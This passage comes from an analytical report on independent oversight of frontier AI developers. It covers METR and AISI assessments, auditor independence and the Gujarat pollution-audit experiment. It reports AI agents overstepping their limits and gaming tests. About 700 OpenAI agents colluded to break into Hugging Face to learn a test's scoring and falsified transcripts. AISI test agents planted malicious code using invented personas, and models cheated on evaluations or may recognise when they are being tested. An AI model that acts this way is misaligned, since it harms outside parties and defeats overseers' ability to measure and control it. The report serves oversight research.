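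METR saw more evidence than the public did. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some results from the company's monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model (METR, 2026), so it also had an unredacted copy of that report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

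### What was wrong with the survey

Anthropic wrote the survey, questioned its own employees and had an interest in the answer. The survey's title named the safety level that the survey would help to rule in or out, and Anthropic put the crucial question in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do.

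Five of the 16 employees did not initially give the most reassuring answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR read summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure. Still, a worried employee may find it harder to stick to her answer in a conversation than on a form, and Anthropic did not ask the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the question too.

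METR also found a counting mistake. One of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted this as a no. The correct count was 15 reassuring answers and one missing answer.

Even a correct count showed very little, because the most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people write in their own percentage.

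METR also wanted a larger survey, though answers from colleagues who use the same tools and talk to each other all day would not be independent. It asked Anthropic to describe more clearly what access participants had to the model and for how long. METR doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In a randomised trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The trial suggests that staff opinion is a poor measure of a model, but because the programmers overrated AI, it gives no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6.

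### What was missing

Anthropic gave no evidence for the claim that AI could automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought the claim was probably true, but wanted to see the argument, perhaps with comparisons between models and human experts in each field. METR could not supply this evidence itself, since it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

Anthropic also considered only full automation. If AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up greatly. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. It agreed with the other four claims it graded.

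METR had independent evidence from its own measurements of Opus 4.6 on software tasks, which it had made for other purposes. The model had also been on sale for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Given this evidence, METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

METR could not have reached its conclusion in the same way before Anthropic released the model, because it drew on months of public use. If a company uses a model only internally, such evidence may never exist.

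### The updated review

METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covered Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was going to state that one employee had not directly answered the question, and to add the word "modest", which had appeared in the survey, to its description of the improvements to the model's tools.

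METR therefore dropped one "significant" issue and one "minor" issue, and changed its rating of Anthropic's presentation of the evidence to sufficient. Describing the survey accurately did not make it better evidence, and METR kept its criticisms of the survey's design and of the wider argument. METR recommends that readers use the original version of its review because that version covers what Anthropic first published.

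METR grades an issue "significant" if it adds real uncertainty without changing the main conclusion, and "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in Anthropic's argument, but it said it would have classed some issues as critical if there had been no outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied more of its own. A minister who saw only the grades could easily think Anthropic's argument was stronger than it was.

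METR published the review on 8 May, according to its *Updates*. The conclusion does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, noted that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests were no longer very informative.

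In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR had already doubted Anthropic's argument in the spring, and it now also doubts part of the conclusion.

METR had much better evidence this time, drawing on internal data and staff interviews in a wider, 11-week investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

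Much of the evidence that AI development is accelerating came from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Evidence from the unreleased models would have changed that conclusion.

METR also considered whether faster growth in Anthropic's computing power had caused the acceleration. It was confident that it had not, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Models may not improve in proportion to researchers' output, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 is another reason to be wary of self-reported productivity.

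Outsiders can check less of this work than of the spring review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was causing the acceleration could give other developers a roadmap for going faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR disclosed the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor might have read it differently.

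By comparison, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report to review another part of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. This offers limited reassurance, because an assessor who has seen few secrets has little to disclose that the company would want removed.

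### Four developers at once

METR sometimes sets its own question instead of starting from a developer's claim. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it studied whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without anyone's knowledge or permission.

METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). An agent needs all three, so good evidence against any one would be reassuring. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

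METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. METR expected the situation to get substantially worse within months. "Plausibly" means that METR could not rule out such a deployment, which is a weaker finding than an estimate of its likelihood.

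A company that had not yet approved the use of its information could leave the exercise without METR saying so, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when the results looked bad. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and did not consider very relevant. The exercise provides useful evidence about the industry as a whole, but a government can't use it to tell which of the four companies is the most dangerous.

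### The attack on Hugging Face

When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, the harm had already happened and the developer had already given an account of it.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July. Later that month OpenAI reported that its own agents had broken in, and The Decoder wrote that they were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. OpenAI and the outside researchers each published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

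METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) changed the public account of the attack on Hugging Face in two ways. People had thought that one or two agents were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR put the number at about 700, out of roughly 1,200 that had communicated with one another, though OpenAI meant to keep them apart. METR also thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and were less focused on stealing answers.

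The test itself was part of the explanation. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route, and agents given impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI had asked METR to examine whether the test contributed. The question was fair, although finding that it did would also shift some blame away from OpenAI's model.

About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also names an internal research model as the main cause. OpenAI deactivated this model after the attack, so METR could not question it or test whether it would do the same again.

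METR checked whether it was missing relevant transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could miss agents that had joined the discussion but never attacked anyone. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random from a separate record of the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An assessor with two records of the same events can often do this kind of check, which takes much less work than reading everything.

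METR estimated that the agents themselves had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications it found were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. METR also relied on AI agents for much of its analysis, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR did not catch them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

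OpenAI's report draws partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. OpenAI also chose the dates that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that investigators should ask what motives drove such behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. METR's investigation examined the agents' reasoning, but its scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

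### AISI's 122 runs

An assessor's own tests can also go wrong. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new simulated network with an older one. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of those runs, in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. The project's human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

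The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. The team relied on general security monitoring because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the test. AISI then searched all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and intends to have METR review the incident.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The results for each model therefore look like this:

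| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall rate of 8% is not close to any individual model's rate, so a government that used it to describe frontier models in general would misjudge every model in the test.

AISI considered several explanations for why the agents misbehaved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents with the right instructions also misbehaved, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

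### What a number of runs can show

If AISI had repeated the exercise, it would probably not have counted exactly 10 again. A 95% interval allows for this kind of chance. It comes from a method that, over many repeated experiments, produces a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. One standard method, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

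where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For 10 runs in 122, the interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%. For Mythos 5 alone it is 11% to 35%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it is 0.5% to 14.5%.

When an assessor sees no failures at all, there is a simpler rule. If a model fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

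(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A hundred runs without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 3%. For AISI's five other models combined, the bound is 3/44, or about 7%. But each of those models had only about nine runs on average, and the exact bound for nine runs is 28%. One of the five could therefore misbehave more often than Mythos 5 did in this test and still not have misbehaved in any of its own runs.

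Low failure rates also matter more when a company uses many agents. Even 300 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. At that rate, 300 of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents could be misbehaving.

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, but AISI's were not. One agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents used, so misbehaviour in one run made it more likely in others. The more the runs influence one another, the less information each one adds. If AISI's 122 runs gave only as much information as 40 independent runs, the interval would widen from 4.5–14.4% to about 3–21%.

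### Why a narrow interval can still mislead

An assessor can narrow an interval by running more tests, but this doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong thing.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can have this effect. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share k of the runs. Only the other runs provide information about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound after n clean runs rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − k)).

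| Runs without a failure | Upper bound if the model never recognises the test | Upper bound if it recognises the test in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

(The 26% is calculated exactly because the 3/n rule is too rough for ten runs.) If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will provide a bound. The assessor seldom knows k. She can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, but the model may have done so without writing it down.

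A test can also overstate the danger. AISI isn't certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario. An agent that mistakes a real person for a character in an exercise might treat that person worse than it would in ordinary use.

Weak elicitation is mainly a problem for tests of capability. If the testers give a model poor tools or too little time, they may see no successes in 100 attempts and correctly report an upper bound of 3% on its success rate. That bound applies to their set-up. An attacker with better tools could succeed much more often, and can also keep trying. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Similarly, when METR reviewed Anthropic's survey, it was especially sceptical that employees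 who had not spent much time with a model could judge the most it might do with better tools.

The choice of tasks matters as much. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of impossible tasks and 0.1% of possible ones. In a test where 35% of the tasks are impossible, it will misbehave about 7% of the time. In ordinary work, where perhaps 1% of tasks are impossible, the rate will be about 0.3%. With enough runs, an assessor could measure the 7% very accurately and still overestimate the rate in ordinary work by a factor of more than 20. A test made up only of easy tasks would underestimate it, which is the more dangerous mistake.

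### Three answers from one test

Sometimes a result depends mostly on how the assessor scores it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

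An assessor's estimate of a model's ability depends on how she scores the runs in which it cheated. The estimate is lowest if she counts them as failures, highest if she counts them as successes, and somewhere in between if she leaves them out. None of these choices is obviously right. Counting a run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these runs may leave her with mostly the easier tasks, which the model had less reason to cheat on.

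The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If the time horizon doubles every four to seven months, the UN panel's range, this difference equals a year and a half to more than two and a half years of progress. A statistical interval around any one estimate would not show this difference, because the interval is calculated under a single scoring rule. The two higher estimates are also beyond what METR's tasks can measure well. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to The Decoder.

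Which estimate matters most depends on the decision. A company deciding how much work it can safely leave to the model should probably look at the lowest estimate, since it doesn't want faked work. An official worried about cyberattacks has less reason to exclude the cheating, because an attacker doesn't care whether a model breaks into a network by the route the testers intended.

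## Who pays and chooses the assessor

Every assessment involves judgement calls, such as METR's choice of how to score the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Assessors also decide which tests to run, when to stop looking, and whether to call a problem "significant" or "critical". An assessor who depends on the developer for money, access or a future job might make each of these decisions slightly in the developer's favour and still believe they were all fair.

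### Influence without dishonesty

Payment is the most familiar source of influence. An evaluator that upsets a paying developer may lose the next contract, so it has a reason to avoid looking closely for problems. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account had much more to lose than the firm did. One safeguard is for someone else to pay. Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk.

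Letting the developer choose its assessor can distort the result even if no money changes hands. Suppose five honest evaluators would each rate a model's danger from 0 to 100, and the right answer is 50. Their ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points because some are more cautious than others. The expected rating is 50 if the evaluator is picked at random, but about 38 if the developer knows which evaluator is most lenient and picks them, because the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. A real developer can't predict ratings this well, so the bias would be smaller, but evaluators may also learn that leniency gets them hired. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. Having someone other than the developer choose the assessor is a stronger safeguard.

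Access is harder to replace than money. An evaluator that loses a client can look for a donor, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts evaluators under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them access in future. Even without a threat from the developer, an evaluator with borderline evidence of deception might write that the results were "mixed" because it hopes to test the next model too. A legal right of access like the European Commission's would remove much of this pressure, and so would a long contract that the developer couldn't end because of an unwelcome finding.

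Developers and evaluators also recruit from the same small group of people. An assessor who would like to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to avoid making enemies there now. Assessors who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they often can't sell them for some time. The proposed safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which assessors can't assess a former employer or join a company they have just assessed.

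Donors can influence an evaluator's reports without ever mentioning them. If an evaluator's largest donor owns shares in a developer, the evaluator's director may hesitate to publish something that would make those shares fall. Disclosing donors' stakes would let readers take this into account, and having many donors would make losing one less damaging to the evaluator.

The last influence is a shared outlook. Evaluators and developers' safety staff often know one another, have read the same books and worry about the same risks. They may investigate loss of control thoroughly but give little thought to other risks, such as fraud. A shared outlook can also make an assessment too alarming, since donors who fear a catastrophe may prefer to fund people who keep finding signs of one. Financial disclosure won't reveal a shared outlook, so the usual proposal is to bring in several evaluators from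 different fields.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence on these questions comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Under the system's rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory. At the price plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

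*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different audit system, run with Gujarat's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under the new rules for two years.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
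- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

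The colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare how honest the auditors were in each group. Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is a reason to focus less on whether an AI evaluator's staff seem honest and more on the terms they work under.

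Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules about six months after the last audits. The fall was modest but concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for readings far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes support one another. Without the repeat readings, for instance, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe from the plant. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, and they caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

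### How far the experiment applies to AI

The new rules worked partly because a second team could go back to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and expect a similar reading. Two good teams testing the same AI model may get very different results because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. If evaluators earned more for matching a repeat test, they might all run the same standard test and stop looking for anything new. Repeat checks would suit factual questions better, such as whether a developer kept the logs it described.

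Gujarat also had a law that required audits, a regulator that could close plants, and 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Few governments have anything comparable for frontier AI. Even with the law, about 30% of the plants in the sample submitted no audit, and the new rules did not clearly change that share. Changing who pays an evaluator would therefore probably not persuade a reluctant developer to let one in.

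The old system's failure is easier to apply to AI. Its auditors already had to rotate and could lose their certificates, but almost a third of their reports were still false. If developers keep choosing and paying their evaluators, similar rules for AI may not achieve much either.

### The evaluators' own standard

In September 2026, days after Amodei and Altman promised to bring in outsiders, the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), setting out the terms it thought they should accept. The Forum is an association of evaluation organisations whose founding members include METR, Transluce and SecureBio. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

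The letter says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. It says the evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies and accept no payment that depends on its findings. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Developers should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding if they reach such conclusions. The letter also asks for evaluators to have the same access as a highly privileged employee, and for prompt publication with narrow redactions.

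Under these conditions, a developer could still pay an evaluator a flat fee. The fee wouldn't depend on the findings, but the developer may consider them when deciding whether to hire the evaluator again. The protected funding that the letter demands would close this gap, although the letter doesn't say where the money should come from.

Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that could become embedded evaluators, and the rule against other business would exclude some of their competitors, especially the big consultancies. The rule is still sensible. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, which gave it a reason not to challenge the company's accounts.

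The letter cites AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of terms that others could adopt. AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist covers, among other things, whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. METR completed the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report.

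### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these safeguards produce only an appearance of independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about an evaluator of oil companies with similar ties to BP and Shell.

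The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published the full details of its staff's conflicts. Bak-Coleman would apply the same test to donors.

Bak-Coleman's post doesn't show that anyone softened a finding, and he says his argument is about the structure and how the public perceives it. A map of connections also can't show how much influence each one carries. He expected people to reply that some donors had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees had sold their shares. He considers this beside the point, but it matters for some of the influences he describes. A former employee who has sold her shares no longer gains when the company does well, even if she still has friends there.

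He reports that people involved in the project responded by directing him to AEF-1. He read it and, on 3 December, published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, about the loopholes in AEF-1.

The clearest loophole is in the question about employment, which covers only people who work for both sides at once, not someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's research, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No" on the checklist. To its credit, METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, though the checklist didn't ask for this. A less scrupulous assessor could have said nothing and still met that part of the standard. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

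AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and is now assessing OpenAI. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The two American heart associations that write treatment guidelines are stricter. They let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

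Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't prevent developers from using future access to influence evaluators, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He is right about access, but no checklist could stop a developer from declining to invite an evaluator back. The donor problem is easier to fix, because the standard could require evaluators to ask their large donors about such stakes and publish the answers.

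### Accenture at Anthropic

Accenture's position at Anthropic would fail the letter's test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in early October 2026 that Anthropic had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic's agreement with Faculty was still unfinished in mid-October.

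Accenture would be in much the same position as Arthur Andersen, with one part of the firm examining a client that another part does business with. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe to use in large companies, that could hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture is big enough to do without Anthropic's money, and its reputation would suffer if it approved a model that went on to cause serious harm, but Andersen was also big enough to do without its client's money and had a reputation to lose.

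There are still reasons to hire a firm like this. A consultancy can put far more people on a project than a small non-profit can, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic has acknowledged that the standards for funding evaluators aren't settled. But if the two companies want outsiders to rely on Faculty's findings, they could at least publish the contract, keep Faculty's staff out of the joint business, and make sure the staff's pay doesn't depend on that business.

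### METR's money

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract to advise the European AI Office. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It is therefore better able to risk losing a developer's goodwill than an evaluator that depends on fees.

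METR has also become stricter about donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company.

METR still partly depends on developers, who give it large amounts of free computing on their models. It uses this for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer withdrew it, METR would have to pay the market price or do less work. Refusing payment also doesn't give METR full control of what it publishes. It assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

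METR's list of donors somewhat supports Bak-Coleman's argument. The list includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt took part. Both men have also spent heavily on AI safety, so it isn't clear whether their money would bias an evaluator, or in which direction. METR could help readers judge by publishing how much each large donor gives and what stakes that donor holds in AI companies.

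AISI is also on the list, so METR would be assessing one of its own donors in its planned review of the misbehaviour in AISI's July tests. METR's expertise makes it a natural choice, but AISI could have asked someone it doesn't fund to check the review.

### The UN panel's donors and members

An expert panel needs nothing from developers to do its work, so it has less reason to worry about future access. But its members' employers, investments and grants can create conflicts of interest, as can whoever funds its meetings and staff.

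The UN panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund whose money comes from eBay's founder. In their July critique, Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel's report did not give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or separate money from help in kind. The report also contained no declarations of members' interests. Members serve in a personal capacity, but any who work for a technology company still depend on it for their salary and may own shares in it. Tucker and colleagues stressed that the missing information was not evidence of capture.

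Other international bodies handle members' interests in different ways.

| Body | What happens to a member's declaration |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can look it up in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | The organisation discloses interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | It stays confidential, and a standing committee reviews it |

Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' interests in a searchable database, as the medicines agency does. They also want a standing committee that can make members withdraw from a discussion, since publishing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. The database would give members less privacy, and a few good candidates might refuse to serve. But the panel needs to convince the readers of its reports, and they can't consult a confidential file.

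The question came up again in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline puts only the word "conflicts" in quotation marks, and "acknowledges" is the outlet's description. The headline doesn't establish whether the UN admitted that a particular member had a conflict or said only that conflicts can arise and that it has a way of dealing with them. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack, published four days before the investigation, was unflattering to OpenAI.

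A shared outlook may have influenced the panel's choice of subjects more than money did. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel's July report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. Those may well be the right priorities, and the panel could show this by explaining how it ranked the subjects it considered.

### What the remedies would cost

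None of the proposed remedies deals with every kind of influence, and each has a price.

| Remedy | Influence it reduces | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry levy | Payment | A small share of developers' AI spending | Future access; control of the fund |
| Public funding | Payment; donors | Taxpayers' money | Pressure from ministers |
| Assignment by a regulator | Selection | A law and a competent regulator | Job prospects; shared outlook |
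| Cooling-off periods | Job prospects | Fewer available experts | Payment and selection |
| Several assessors at once | Selection; shared outlook | More fees, staff time and security risk | Any influence the assessors have in common |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy of 0.05% of what leading companies invest in general-purpose AI. A company investing $100 billion a year would pay $50 million, about what some of the largest American companies pay for their financial audits. Four companies of that size would raise $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR's donors promised over six months. The levy would go into a fund that would both pay and choose the assessors, and rotate them after a set period.

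A levy could easily bring back the developer influence it was meant to remove. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, but they also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, convene the non-profit's founders and provide the initial money. Developers could then influence who sets the rules for choosing assessors. A voluntary levy would also raise nothing from a company that refused to join.

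Governments can fund assessment through taxes, as Britain does with AISI, which had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff at the start of 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. A rich country can afford this, but many others can't. Politicians also control the funding, and CAISI's silence since June shows that they can silence an institute that depends on them.

Assignment by a regulator is the closest of these remedies to the Gujarat experiment. It needs a law that makes developers admit an assessor they didn't choose, and officials who know enough to choose well. A random draw could send a biosecurity group to examine a model's hacking ability, so the regulator would have to draw from a list of suitable organisations for each risk. Currently, even the EU's Code leaves developers to find their own outside evaluators. The AI Office has begun to consider who should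 qualify, and has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

Cooling-off periods burden evaluators' staff most. If a staff member could earn $300,000 a year more at a developer, a two-year ban on joining any company she had assessed would cost her $600,000. Some people would refuse the job unless the evaluator paid them more. A ban on assessing a former employer would exclude people who know where the company keeps its records and which of its claims to doubt. A less restrictive rule would let a recent employee explain how the company works but give someone else the final say on the findings, much as the heart associations do.

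Embedding several assessors at once multiplies the fees, the hours that developers' engineers spend answering questions, and the number of outsiders who could leak a secret. It also prevents a developer from relying on one friendly evaluator, and lets readers see where honest experts disagree. OpenAI already has four embedded evaluators, but it gave each a different question, so none is checking another's answer. To get these benefits, two teams would have to examine the same claim, and both would need the right to publish, because otherwise the developer could release only the more favourable report.

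## The staff, skills, computing and time required

An assessor with no obligations to developers still needs staff who can test a model, and enough computing and time to test it properly.

### The skills, task by task

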